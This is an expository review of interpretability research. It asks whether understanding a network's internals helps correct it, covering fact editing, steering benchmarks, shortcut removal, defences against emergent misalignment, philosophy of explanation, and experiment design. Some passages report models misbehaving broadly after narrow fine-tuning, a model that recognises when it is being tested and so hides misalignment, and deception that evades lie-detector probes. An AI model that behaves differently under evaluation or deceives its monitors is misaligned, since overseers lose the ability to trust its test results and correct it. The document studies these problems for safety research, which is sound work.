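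## Does knowing the mechanism help anyone correct the network?

Besides steering a network, people can use an account of its internals to choose which weights to edit, which features to remove, or what to hold fixed while the network trains further. To judge whether the account helped, we need to know how well they could have corrected the network without it, for example by rewording the prompt or by fine-tuning (training a finished network further on new examples).

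### Where a fact is stored and where to edit it

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested the assumption that the way to change a fact in a language model is to find where the model stores it and edit that part. They used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, and 652 facts that it already completed correctly.

They located the facts with an existing method, causal tracing. For the sentence "The Space Needle is in the city of", it works as follows:

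1. Run the model and save its activations. "Seattle" gets a probability of 0.923.
2. Add random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle" and run the model again. The probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the saved activations at one word in a few neighbouring layers.
4. Calculate how much of the lost probability came back:

tracing effect = (p_restored − p_noisy) / (p_original − p_noisy)

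If restoring some layers raises the probability to 0.47, the tracing effect is about 0.51, which suggests that those layers carry much of the information about the city.

The researchers edited the facts mainly with ROME, which changes one weight matrix in one layer so that the model gives a chosen false answer. They measured success by the rewrite score, the rise in the false answer's probability divided by the largest rise possible. By default, ROME edits layer 6 of GPT-J, a layer chosen from tracing effects averaged over many facts. If tracing shows where to edit, edits at layer 6 should work best on the facts with the largest tracing effects there.

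The correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was instead slightly negative (−0.13), and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%. One reason may be that edits rarely failed. The average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left tracing little variation to explain. But Hase and colleagues got the same result with other editing methods, measures of success and models.

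They then made the editing task more like tracing, by giving the model a noisy input and editing the model to restore the right answer. Tracing effects now correlated with editing success, but always editing the same early or middle layer still worked better than using tracing to choose one. Tracing shows where information about a fact passes through the network, but an edit somewhere else can apparently override that information.

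### Edits that work in many places

Researchers also treat a successful edit as evidence that they have found where the network encodes a concept. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, examined this inference using truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. Following an earlier method, they trained a probe on each head to distinguish truthful from false answers, then steered the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. This improved the model's answers much more than steering 16 random heads did.

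However, the steering vectors came from the same activations as the probes, so a head with a poor probe probably also got a poor vector. Wang and Veitch therefore replaced the vectors with edits to the chosen heads' outputs, trained to make truthful answers more likely relative to false ones. Editing the 16 selected heads then worked about as well as applying the same training across the whole model, but in many cases editing the random heads did too.

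They then edited 24 randomly chosen heads, one at a time. For five of them, the edit worked as well as training the whole model, though none of the five had an accurate probe. If the sample is typical, editing about a fifth of all heads would work, so a successful edit is weak evidence of where truthfulness is encoded. The heads selected by probes kept only a small advantage on multiple-choice questions, where the model ranks prewritten answers.

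Choosing the right heads mattered a great deal for the simple steering vectors, but not once the researchers could train each edit on examples of the behaviour they wanted.

### Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, made a broader comparison, using Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion weights. The goal was to make a model include a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while following an unrelated instruction. Another language model scored each response from 0 to 2 for the concept (*c*), the instruction (*i*) and fluency (*f*). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

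3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

A response with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5 overall, and a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero. This penalises steering that adds the concept but ruins the answer. The researchers also tested how well most of the methods detected each concept in text.

| Method | Detection, AUC | Steering, out of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | Not tested | 0.615 |
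| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

LoRA fine-tunes a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains one direction for both detection and steering. It came closest to fine-tuning among the methods that act on activations. Prompting's score also rose from about 0.71 in the smaller model to 1.07 in the larger one, while sparse autoencoders scored about 0.17 or less in both.

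*AxBench* relied on feature descriptions that mostly reflect which inputs activate a feature. The later *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) nearly tripled the sparse autoencoders' steering score by selecting features according to their effect on the model's output instead. At one layer of the larger model, this made sparse autoencoders the best of the methods that act on activations, and at another layer they reached 90.7% of the best method's score.

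In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) matched features to user-assigned tags from posts on the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites and tuned the steering strength separately for each feature. For several subject areas, steering then did about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*, though not as well as prompting. The comparison with LoRA is loose because the concepts were different. The new, simpler labels also improved prompting, so they might have helped LoRA too. Selecting features by their effect on the output made only a modest difference in this study, so it is unclear how much of steering's earlier weakness came from poor descriptions rather than from features with little influence.

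Prompting also outperformed the interpretability methods in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024), which tested four of them on ten simple topics, such as coffee and San Francisco. Interventions often made the text less coherent. The most successful of the four methods uses the model's own output weights to translate activations into a list of the words they make more likely.

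These comparisons are demanding because developers train chat models to follow instructions, and it is easy to ask for a mention of coffee. It is much harder to write a prompt against a flaw nobody has noticed.

### Removing a shortcut by hand

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, studied a classifier trained to tell professors from nurses using short biographies. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. Gender therefore predicted the label perfectly, and the training data could not reveal whether the classifier was relying on it. The test data had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

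The classifier used activations from Pythia-70M, a small language model. The researchers corrected it in four steps:

1. Use sparse autoencoders to find the features with the largest effect on the classifier's answers in the training data. There were 67.
2. Inspect each feature by reading the texts that activate it most and the words it makes more likely.
3. Set to zero every feature that seems irrelevant to profession. The researchers removed 55, including some that promoted language associated with women.
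4. If necessary, train the classifier again on the original, biased data with those features still removed.

The table compares this method with others. Balanced labels are labelled biographies that include male nurses and female professors.

| Method | Used balanced labels? | Accuracy for profession | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | No | 61.9% | 24.4% |
| Classifier restricted to a list of concepts | No | 83.3% | 67.7% |
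| Features removed by hand | No | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| Features removed by hand, then retrained | No | 93.1% | 89.0% |
| The 55 features most responsible for gender removed | Yes | 88.5% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons removed by the same criterion | Yes | 75.5% | 41.5% |
| Classifier trained on balanced labels | Yes | 93.0% | 91.9% |

Here, understanding the internals clearly made the network more robust. Removing features that people picked by hand even gave better worst-group accuracy than removing features chosen with balanced labels. The sparse autoencoders were also essential, because when the researchers tried to judge individual neurons instead, they could interpret almost none of them and gave up.

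However, the people judging the features had designed the test, so they knew that gender was the shortcut. Someone who knew this could also have swapped the names and pronouns in the training biographies without looking inside the network. The comparison doesn't include this option. The experiment would have been more convincing if the judges hadn't known what to look for.

The last row of the table is close to the last-layer retraining that Kirichenko and colleagues used on the bird photographs. It needs no inspection and gave slightly better worst-group accuracy than removing features by hand, but it requires labelled examples in which gender does not predict profession. Both corrections also depend on the network already representing the core feature, as the bird classifiers did. Neither can add that feature to a network that has learned only the shortcut.

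*Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) found that blocking a clinical language model's features for artefacts in the text improved its predictions, while blocking the same number of features related to mortality made them worse. The benefit therefore depended on which features the researchers blocked, not simply on giving the model less information.

### Keeping a narrow lesson narrow

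Another group of corrections deals with emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a language model on a narrow kind of bad example makes it misbehave much more widely. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) recounts the original finding, in which a model trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. These questions lie outside the fine-tuning data, so the misbehaviour occurs under distribution shift. The corrections usually aim to let the model learn the narrow task without the wider change.

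Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning for this purpose in 2025. They used interpretability methods to find unwanted directions in the activations, then removed those directions during fine-tuning. For a direction *d* of length 1, each activation vector *h* becomes

h′ = h − (h · d)d

Removing the direction d = (1, 0) from h = (3, 1) leaves (0, 1), so the network has to learn the task without using that direction. After training, the researchers stop removing it and test the network as usual. Drake and Eberstadt (2026) report in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* that this reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code about tenfold in a Qwen model with 32 billion weights and about sixfold in a Mistral model with 24 billion. The networks behaved differently on new questions even though nobody had trained them on the right answers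 to those questions.

Nadaf went further by finding the directions before any harmful fine-tuning. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model processed the same text twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. The differences in activations gave a small set of directions. Removing them throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing an equal number of random directions had no effect. But the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour in the fine-tuning data, so the intervention may have blocked learning from that data altogether instead of only stopping the behaviour from generalising.

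Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, preserved more of the narrow lesson. They compared a normal Llama model with a misaligned copy, looking for sparse autoencoder features whose activation had changed. They then steered with each candidate, keeping those that could make the normal model misbehave and repair the misaligned one. This left 20 features. During fine-tuning, a penalty discouraged these features from moving in the harmful direction. For a feature that rises with misalignment, the penalty is proportional to

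max(0, z − z_base)²

where *z* is the feature's current activation and *z_base* is its activation in the original model. If *z_base* is 1.0, a rise to 1.5 adds 0.25, while a fall to 0.8 adds nothing.

Penalising the features selected by the steering test reduced emergent misalignment by an average of 93% across six domains of bad advice or insecure code. Incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and performance on the narrow task fell by about 4%. The features came from a model trained on bad financial advice but also worked in the other domains. Penalising random features, or those that had changed the most, was much less effective, so the steering test provided useful information that a description of the activations did not.

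When training continued for longer, misalignment gradually returned, even under a strong penalty. The researchers found new features in the same layer that could now produce it, and adding those features to the penalty kept misalignment lower. The original 20 features accurately described one important way the network produced the behaviour, but the network could learn others.

In another setting, Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned all the weights of two Qwen models on bad medical advice while steering the activations away from a direction associated with misalignment. The share of misaligned answers rose from about 19% to 28% in the larger model and from about 24% to 50% in the smaller one. Steering in random directions did not increase it. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that removing the direction works when that direction offers an easy way to learn a task, such as writing insecure code, but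 not when the harmful behaviour is spread more widely through the network.

### Corrections that use only data and prompts

A different explanation of that failure follows from preventive steering, which adds the harmful direction during training. Because the steering already supplies the direction, training tends to build less of it into the weights, and may even move them the other way. By the same reasoning, steering away from the direction would tend to make training build more of it into the weights to compensate.

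*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) compares preventive steering with defences that don't require inspecting the network's internals. The simplest adds harmless examples to the fine-tuning data, equal to 5% of its size. A refined version selects harmless examples that a normal model predicts well but misaligned models predict badly. Those misaligned models had been trained on different subjects from the one under test. The table shows the share of misaligned answers that a Qwen model with 7 billion weights gave to general questions.

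| Fine-tuning data | No defence | Random harmless examples | Selected harmless examples | Preventive steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Bad legal advice | 25.3% | 2.3% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Bad medical advice | 19.8% | 4.4% | 1.5% | 0.2% |
| Bad security advice | 26.3% | 1.4% | 1.3% | 1.8% |

On average across the four datasets, selected examples reduced emergent misalignment by 94.3%, and preventive steering reduced it by 96.6%. Even random examples reduced it by about 87%. The scores come from single runs, so the difference between the best two methods may not be meaningful.

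The side effects differed more. Models trained with the selected examples still learned the narrow task, whereas preventive steering often interfered with it, reducing the narrow behaviour on legal questions from 22.7% of answers to 3.9%. Preventive steering also did serious harm in reinforcement learning, where a network learns from rewards for its own answers. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised a smaller model's accuracy on mathematics problems from 66.3% to 90.7%. With preventive steering, accuracy stayed at 66.0% or fell to 38.3%, depending on the strength. With harmless examples mixed in, accuracy reached 91.3%. However, preventive steering left the model's answers more coherent after ordinary fine-tuning.

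*BLOCK-EM* outperformed preventive steering and three other defences, but was not compared with mixing in harmless data. Its 93% reduction is similar to what Kaczér and colleagues achieved with selected examples, though the two studies used different models and test questions, so the figures do not show which method is better.

Changing the training prompt or stopping training early can also help. In inoculation prompting, the training prompt explicitly asks for the bad behaviour, so the model can fit the data with less of a general shift toward harmful behaviour. Drake and Eberstadt found that this reduced the rate of misaligned answers after training on insecure code from 4.75% to zero. It was much less effective in the 7-billion-weight model that Kaczér and colleagues tested. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that stopping training early prevented emergent misalignment from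 code but not from medical data, where the misalignment appeared early and could not be separated from learning the task.

### When an account can replace missing labels

These results may be mixed because knowing the mechanism helps most when nobody has examples from after the shift. Hase and colleagues knew the answer they wanted for each fact. Wang and Veitch had pairs of truthful and false answers, and Wu and colleagues could describe each concept in a prompt. Training and prompting could use this information directly, so understanding the internals could add little.

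The biography classifier is the best evidence for this explanation because Marks and colleagues tested it with and without balanced labels. Removing features and retraining without balanced labels came within three percentage points of the worst-group accuracy that ordinary training reached with them. The human judgements about features had replaced nearly all the information in the missing labels. But this is one small model with one known shortcut, so it is uncertain how far the result extends.

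As with the two-feature classifier, the judgement about which features to distrust came from people, not from the network. Inspection gave the researchers 67 features to consider, instead of every property a biography might have. Such a list could be very valuable when nobody suspects the shortcut, provided that its descriptions are accurate and its readers can tell which features should matter.

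This explanation fits emergent misalignment less well. Ordinary harmless conversations are plentiful and already resemble the questions on which the model misbehaves, so the missing examples were easy to supply. Finding the features in *BLOCK-EM* also required a misaligned model and 44 prompts that revealed its behaviour. Nadaf found the directions without either, but had to anticipate that recklessness would be the problem.

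The kind of knowledge matters as well as the available data. Marks and colleagues selected features by estimating the effect of setting them to zero, then corrected the classifier by zeroing them. Ustaomeroglu and Qu tested whether raising or lowering each feature changed the model's behaviour, then restrained the same features in training. Causal tracing also involves an intervention, but it restores activations, which is very different from rewriting weights. Tracing became more informative when Hase and colleagues made the two tasks alike.

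Drake and Eberstadt's results show that countering the misalignment direction can reduce misalignment after training but increase it during training. Removing the direction from a model already trained on openly harmful advice cut its misaligned answers from 21% to 10%. Someone might reasonably have concluded from that test that they should steer away from the direction during training too, but doing so increased misalignment in the medical experiments.

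## Is understanding that gives no control still understanding?

Suppose a researcher knows exactly what a misalignment direction does in a trained model and, because of that knowledge, steers the model the wrong way during training. We could say that the researcher understands the model but can't control it, or that the failure shows that their understanding is incomplete. The choice depends on what understanding requires, which philosophers of science have long debated. Interpretability researchers have taken up several of their positions.

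### Knowing what would change

Philosophers once widely held that to explain an event is to deduce it from a general law and the circumstances. *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little* (2021) notes that a deduction can meet these conditions without explaining anything. For example, we can deduce a coming storm from a falling barometer and a law linking the two, but the barometer doesn't explain the storm, and pushing its needle back up wouldn't prevent the storm.

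James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) builds a theory of explanation on this kind of idea. On his interventionist view, we explain an outcome by showing how it would differ if its causes were different. An ideal intervention changes one variable and affects the outcome only through that variable. If the outcome would change under such an intervention, the variable is a cause. The relationship between them must also be invariant, meaning it continues to hold under at least some of these interventions.

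The view concerns what would happen under a manipulation, whether or not anyone can carry it out. The Moon causes tides, though nobody can move the Moon. Some earlier theories defined causes in terms of free human action, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives reasons to think this basis is too narrow. Woodward treats human actions as natural events like any others. This matters for neural networks because concepts can share activations. A researcher may be unable to change a text's formality without also changing its sentiment, but it can still be true that changing the formality alone would have altered the output.

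The result of the manipulation doesn't have to be useful either. On this view, knowing that a manipulation would change nothing, or that an attempt at control would fail, is part of understanding the network. Someone who could have predicted that all 29 of Liu's attempts to steer medical answers would fail would have understood that direction better than someone who expected any to succeed.

Causal tracing is a harder case, because it hardly helped Hase and colleagues choose which layer to edit. An interventionist can reply that tracing correctly shows the effect of restoring activations, which is a different question from which layer to edit. If so, even an account that covers only one narrow what-if question gives some understanding. Interventionists therefore treat understanding as a matter of degree, and an account is deeper when it covers a wider range of changes.

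### Asking only for correct forecasts

Li and colleagues, who forecast which rule their bracket networks would follow, call their aim instrumentalist. Instrumentalists hold that science aims to predict what we observe, whereas scientific realists hold that theories describe real things, such as quarks and gravity. Li and colleagues treat hierarchical structure as part of their own model of a network's behaviour, without insisting that the network applies its rule through a hierarchical mechanism.

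Li and colleagues' best argument is that other sciences often work this way. Geneticists learned from correlations that red-haired people have a different tolerance for painkillers. Interventions can also mislead. Editing a gene with CRISPR can activate p53, a protein that suppresses tumours, so experimenters may unknowingly select cells in which p53 works badly. Li and colleagues see no reason to expect mechanisms to be easier to isolate in a neural network. They hope that forecasts will eventually provide something like engineering tolerances, which state the conditions under which an instrument may fail.

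On this view, a lack of control doesn't count against understanding. But forecasts can be accurate without understanding. The models that Karvonen and colleagues trained became better at forecasting their own behaviour without anyone learning what caused it. In *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out more generally that a researcher can predict a property by fitting a curve to past training runs without knowing what drives it. They regard prediction, intervention and design as necessary but not sufficient signs of understanding.

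Li and colleagues could answer that they want forecasts that come from an interpretation a person can state, and they say that full understanding requires several levels of analysis. But by that standard, correct forecasts alone are not enough. The two papers share an author, Naomi Saphra, and their positions are probably closer than their slogans suggest.

### Asking how the parts work together

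In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook argue that researchers should study complex AI systems much as biologists study organisms. Many explanation methods show which input features mattered for one decision, but Kästner and Crook think that no collection of such results reveals how the whole system works. They recommend splitting a behaviour into sub-functions, finding the part that performs each one, and putting the parts back together to see how they produce the behaviour.

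Kästner and Crook use the example of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. If someone sticks a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. Highlighting the label as important doesn't explain why the model relied on it. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the error easy to explain and predict. Kästner and Crook argue that safety requires this kind of knowledge as well as testing, because nobody can test every input.

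The mechanist and interventionist views overlap. Woodward (2011), in *Mechanisms revisited*, argues that we can describe a mechanism through organised information about which changes make a difference, and where and when they do. Mechanists emphasise the organisation more. They would not be satisfied with a list of layers where restoring activations brings back "Seattle" until someone showed how those layers produce the word.

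The simplified transformers that Friedman and colleagues built are a good test because they kept much of the original's organisation. One version failed on new bracket patterns, and a mechanist can rightly say that it left out part of the mechanism. But the researchers found the omission by comparing predictions on new inputs. Mechanists therefore need forecasts to check their accounts, even if they don't define understanding as forecasting.

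### Stating what a claim covers

Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to state three things with every claim about a network's internals: the quantity they want to know, the class of interventions that defines it, and the conditions under which the conclusion transfers. They also ask researchers to say which rival hypotheses their evidence can't rule out. They don't offer a general definition of understanding.

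Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not. Looking at them, weighing them or picking them up reveals no difference, but a magnet does. Likewise, what researchers can discover about a network depends on how they can interact with it. If sentiment and topic always change together in the data, a method that learns from those changes cannot separate them.

They also propose that different tasks require different degrees of separation between variables:

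- **Yes-or-no classification** can work even if the recovered variables are reversible linear mixtures of the true ones.
- **Steering** requires separating a group of related variables from the rest.
- **Editing knowledge** requires separating each variable from every other.

In the earlier example, a researcher who has only mixtures of formality and sentiment can still classify texts by formality, but can't edit formality alone by changing one mixture. A failure of control therefore doesn't prove that the reading was false.

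According to Joshi and colleagues, a vector that reliably makes a model more polite is a "control handle" on politeness. To claim that it is the model's own politeness variable, a researcher needs further evidence, such as effects that transfer to other inputs and leave unrelated behaviour unchanged.

The relabelling experiment in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* supports this distinction, because it showed that the vectors partly promoted particular words. The weakness of the identifiability view is that someone still has to think of changing the labels. Under this view, researchers should state their transfer conditions, but in a large language model they may not know which conditions matter.

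### Should interpretability aim to be useful?

Researchers also disagree about what the field should try to achieve. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda and colleagues announced that complete reverse-engineering was no longer the main goal of their team at Google DeepMind. They now choose a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, then measure progress on a proxy task, a concrete test that stands in for the problem. They try simple methods first, including ones that don't look inside the network.

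Nanda and colleagues' main example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model from Anthropic. Its rate of misaligned behaviour in existing tests had fallen to 0%, partly because it had become better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. Nanda and colleagues class this as work with model internals but not as interpretability, because its main purpose was control. They add that such a vector might contain concepts related to misalignment and so cause the misaligned behaviour itself, though they doubt this happened here.

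They also say they learned far more about sparse autoencoders from concrete tests, such as whether probes generalise to new inputs, than from months of improving how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed activations.

Others defended interpretability as a science. Bau's *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025) answered the pragmatists with the story of Venetian glassmaking. As Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) summarise the argument in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, nobody yet knows which techniques will lead to useful insights. A reader of the DeepMind post made a similar objection, asking how Newton or Darwin could have predicted the uses of their theories before developing them.

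Nanda and colleagues concede that undirected research may produce the most important breakthroughs, and they want part of the field to pursue it. But they think too many researchers already prefer it, and that intellectual satisfaction is a poor guide to truth or importance. They also deny that proxy tasks rule out understanding. In one such task, researchers had to discover a hidden goal that other researchers had trained into a model.

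Leo Gao (2025) argues in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that understanding lasts longer than a fix that merely works. People who know why a software repair works can often tell which changes would break it, whereas people who switched settings until the fault disappeared don't know when it will return. The argument applies to distribution shift because future AI systems may differ greatly from current ones.

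Gao also reports progress. In 2022, researchers explained how a model completes sentences like "Bob gave the keys to" by identifying a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. Gao's team has since explained behaviours of similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. But the team found these circuits in new models it had trained to be sparse, so the results are only loosely comparable. Gao admits that every existing method still scores zero on the strictest tests of understanding.

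One reader replied that full understanding is unattainable. Answering every question about a network with certainty would require showing that no hidden structure in it could overturn any of the answers. Networks can also compensate when researchers remove a part, which makes even approximate answers difficult. The reader still wanted ambitious work to continue because it may carry over better to future systems.

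Joshi and colleagues object to the pragmatists for a different reason. They argue that success on a proxy task is weak evidence of success on the real goal unless it rules out explanations that would pass the proxy and fail the goal. A pragmatist could point to DeepMind's linear probe for harmful intent, which transferred almost perfectly to new jailbreaks without any proof of identifiability. That test provided evidence of transfer, though only for the kinds of prompt it contained. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge the risk of relying on proxies, warning that a lie detector might pass a test by catching open admissions, such as "I should lie now", and still miss strategic deception.

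### Usefulness as a standard of success

Orgad and colleagues propose judging interpretability by whether its findings lead people to decisions they would not otherwise have made. They ask how precisely a paper specifies an action and how well it tests the result. They also want comparisons with ordinary methods such as prompting and fine-tuning. At a 2025 workshop on the subject, 21.8% of submitted papers had at least one reviewer who described the work as insufficiently actionable.

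They say they agree with Bau that not every project has to produce an immediate application. They also claim, more ambitiously, that a successful application is evidence that a finding reflects the network and not a quirk of the analysis. Wang and Veitch's results limit this claim. Their edits to randomly chosen attention heads succeeded, which shows that an edit can be useful even if it rests on a mistaken account of where the network encodes a concept.

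*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* raises a different worry. Interpretability takes extra effort, but reviewers compare it with methods that don't. The research that survives may then be whatever outperformed those methods, even if other research produced more understanding.

Hullman, in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, thinks both programmes leave the word "task" too vague. A well-defined task specifies the possible facts, the available actions, the information people receive and how each action scores. Researchers can then calculate how much any explanation could help.

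Suppose an auditor must decide whether developers trained a model on toxic comments, and half of all models have this history. Guessing is right 50% of the time. If an ideal reasoner with the same information would be right 90% of the time, explanations could improve the auditor's accuracy by up to 40 percentage points. If instead 90% of models have this history and the ideal reasoner would be right 92% of the time, explanations could add at most two points, because always answering yes is right 90% of the time.

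Hullman also recommends recording how likely auditors think each possibility is, as well as what they decide. If they decide badly, researchers can then tell whether the auditors learned too little from the explanation or failed to use what they learned. This lets one study measure understanding and usefulness separately.

### Three different merits

These positions differ on what counts as "understanding", but all of them allow us to distinguish three merits of an account. It can be true of the network, it can be useful to a person, and acting on it can improve the network. An instrumentalist may prefer to say that an account predicts well rather than that it is true, but can still separate that merit from the other two.

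A true explanation may not be useful if people can't follow it. Orgad and colleagues treat an explanation's faithfulness and its understandability as independent. They also cite research in which chess grandmasters benefited from learning new concepts found in the internals of AlphaZero, a chess-playing network, with no change to the network itself.

| Case | Is the account true of the network? | Does it help a person? | Does the network improve? |
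|---|---|---|---|
| Causal tracing of facts | Yes, for restored activations | Hardly, when choosing a layer to edit | No |
| Chess concepts from AlphaZero | Apparently | Yes, players learn from them | No |
| Counterfactual simulation | Largely, on the tasks tested | Yes, it flags doubtful answers | No |
| Hand-picked features in the biography classifier | Largely | Yes, it guides the correction | Yes |
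| Harmless examples in fine-tuning data | No account needed | No account needed | Yes |

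## Which experiments could separate understanding from control?

An account of a network can be true without being useful, but the evidence for this comes from different networks, people and tasks. It doesn't show whether one person, working on one network, could gain either understanding or control without the other. To find out, researchers would have to measure understanding and control on the same networks and try to change each separately.

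### The logic of a double dissociation

Neuropsychologists faced a similar problem when they asked whether speaking and understanding speech are separate abilities. Some patients with brain damage understood language but could no longer speak, while others produced fluent but jumbled speech and understood little. This pattern is called a double dissociation, a term Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced in 1955.

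For neural networks, a double dissociation requires one manipulation that improves forecasts without changing control, and another that improves control without changing forecasts. Suppose people forecast a network's outputs after a distribution shift and then try to repair the network. One group receives a true account of the network's internals, another receives labelled examples from after the shift, and a comparison group receives neither.

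| What people receive | Correct forecasts | Successful repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60% | 40% |
| A true account of the internals | 80% | 40% |
| Labelled examples | 60% | 70% |

No single quantity, such as general insight into the network, can explain both columns if having more of it never makes forecasts or repairs worse. The people with the account forecast better than the people with the examples, so they would need to have more of it, but they repair worse, so they would also need to have less. Schmidt and Biafora (2023), in *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm*, prove the same point about conscious perception. If one measure of awareness rises while another falls, the two measures can't both depend on a single source in this way.

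Comparing the account group directly with the examples group avoids the need to prove that a score stayed exactly the same. This is an advantage because failing to detect a change is weak evidence that nothing changed.

If we remove the row for labelled examples, the contradiction disappears, because the account might have raised *u* enough to improve forecasts but not enough to affect repairs. Schmidt, Wolkersdorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Unconscious cognition without post hoc selection artifacts*, compare an insensitive measure to a barometer with a sticky needle, which never moves the wrong way but may stay still when the pressure changes. A repair score can likewise stay the same when *u* changes, either because nearly every attempt fails or because nearly every attempt succeeds, as with the edits to facts in GPT-J.

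Even a double dissociation doesn't show that two abilities have nothing in common. *Dissociating visuo-spatial and verbal working memory* describes a memory model with no separate verbal and spatial modules that still reproduces a double dissociation between verbal and spatial tasks. Forecasting a network's behaviour and repairing the network might likewise draw on much of the same knowledge in different proportions.

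Researchers also apply this logic to the parts of a network. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) tests whether ablating one set of directions impairs one task while ablating another set impairs a different task. Such a test can show how a network divides its work, but it doesn't measure what a person can do with an account of the network.

### Design 1: forecasts registered before the shift

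In the first design, three groups forecast how a network will behave after a distribution shift. One group reads an account of the network's internals. Another reads a sham account, which matches the true one in length and style but describes a different network trained on the same task. The third sees only the network's past outputs. If the true account helps because it is true, its readers should forecast more accurately than both other groups. The sham account controls for the confidence any detailed document might inspire and for general facts about the task that both accounts contain.

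The forecasters have to make their forecasts before anyone knows what the shift will be. They could register forecasts for a long list of possible shifts, and a third party could later draw one at random. Their score is the share of forecasts that are correct.

To measure control as well, the researchers then ask each person to choose an edit that should produce a specified change in behaviour, and test the edit under the same shift. If the accounts that most improved forecasts also most improved the edits, that would be evidence against a distinction between understanding and control. If the true account improved neither, the question would stay open, because nobody would have gained measurable understanding.

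### How many forecasts this requires

Suppose the researchers expect readers of the true account to get 80% of forecasts right and the outputs-only group to get 60% right. They choose a two-sided test at the 5% level, so if the groups were really equal, they would wrongly report a difference one time in 20. They also want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, give an approximate formula for the number needed in each group:

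n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two expected shares and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.842 from the 80% power.

1. The average is 0.70, so the first term is 1.96 × √0.42 ≈ 1.270.
2. The second term is 0.842 × √0.40 ≈ 0.533.
3. The sum is 1.803, so n ≈ 1.803² / 0.20² ≈ 81.2.

Each group therefore needs about 82 independent forecasts, or 246 for the three groups. Smaller differences would need more, for example 357 per group to distinguish 70% from 60%.

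Forecasts about the same network are usually not independent. If the account omits an important variable, many forecasts about that network may fail together. Forecasts by the same person, or about nearly identical inputs, can also fail together. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives a standard correction for related observations, which is to multiply the sample size by

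1 + (m − 1) × ICC

where m is the number of forecasts per network. The ICC, or intracluster correlation coefficient, is 0 if forecasts about one network are no more alike than forecasts about different networks. It is 1 if they are always all right or all wrong together. With ten forecasts per network and an ICC of 0.5, the multiplier is 5.5, so each group needs 451 forecasts, spread over 46 networks.

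| Forecasts per network | Networks per group, ICC = 0.05 | Networks per group, ICC = 0.5 | Networks per group, ICC = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82 | 82 | 82 |
| 10 | 12 | 46 | 82 |
| 100 | 5 | 42 | 82 |

When the ICC is high, extra forecasts about the same network add little. At an ICC of 0.5, each group needs at least 41 networks, however many forecasts people make about each one.

All three groups can study the same networks, so differences in how hard the networks are to forecast don't bias the comparison between groups. But an account may help with some networks and not others, so a thousand forecasts about one network would be evidence about that network only. An account may also help under some shifts and not others, so the third party should draw a new shift for each network.

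### Forecasts from explanations

The existing experiments closest to this design have mostly found that explanations don't help. *ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations of a language model's answers improve forecasts of its answers to new questions. The yes-or-no questions covered 12 topics, such as hiring decisions and harmful requests, and each came from a template with five blanks. To create a distribution shift, the test questions filled these blanks with new combinations of familiar phrases and with new phrases.

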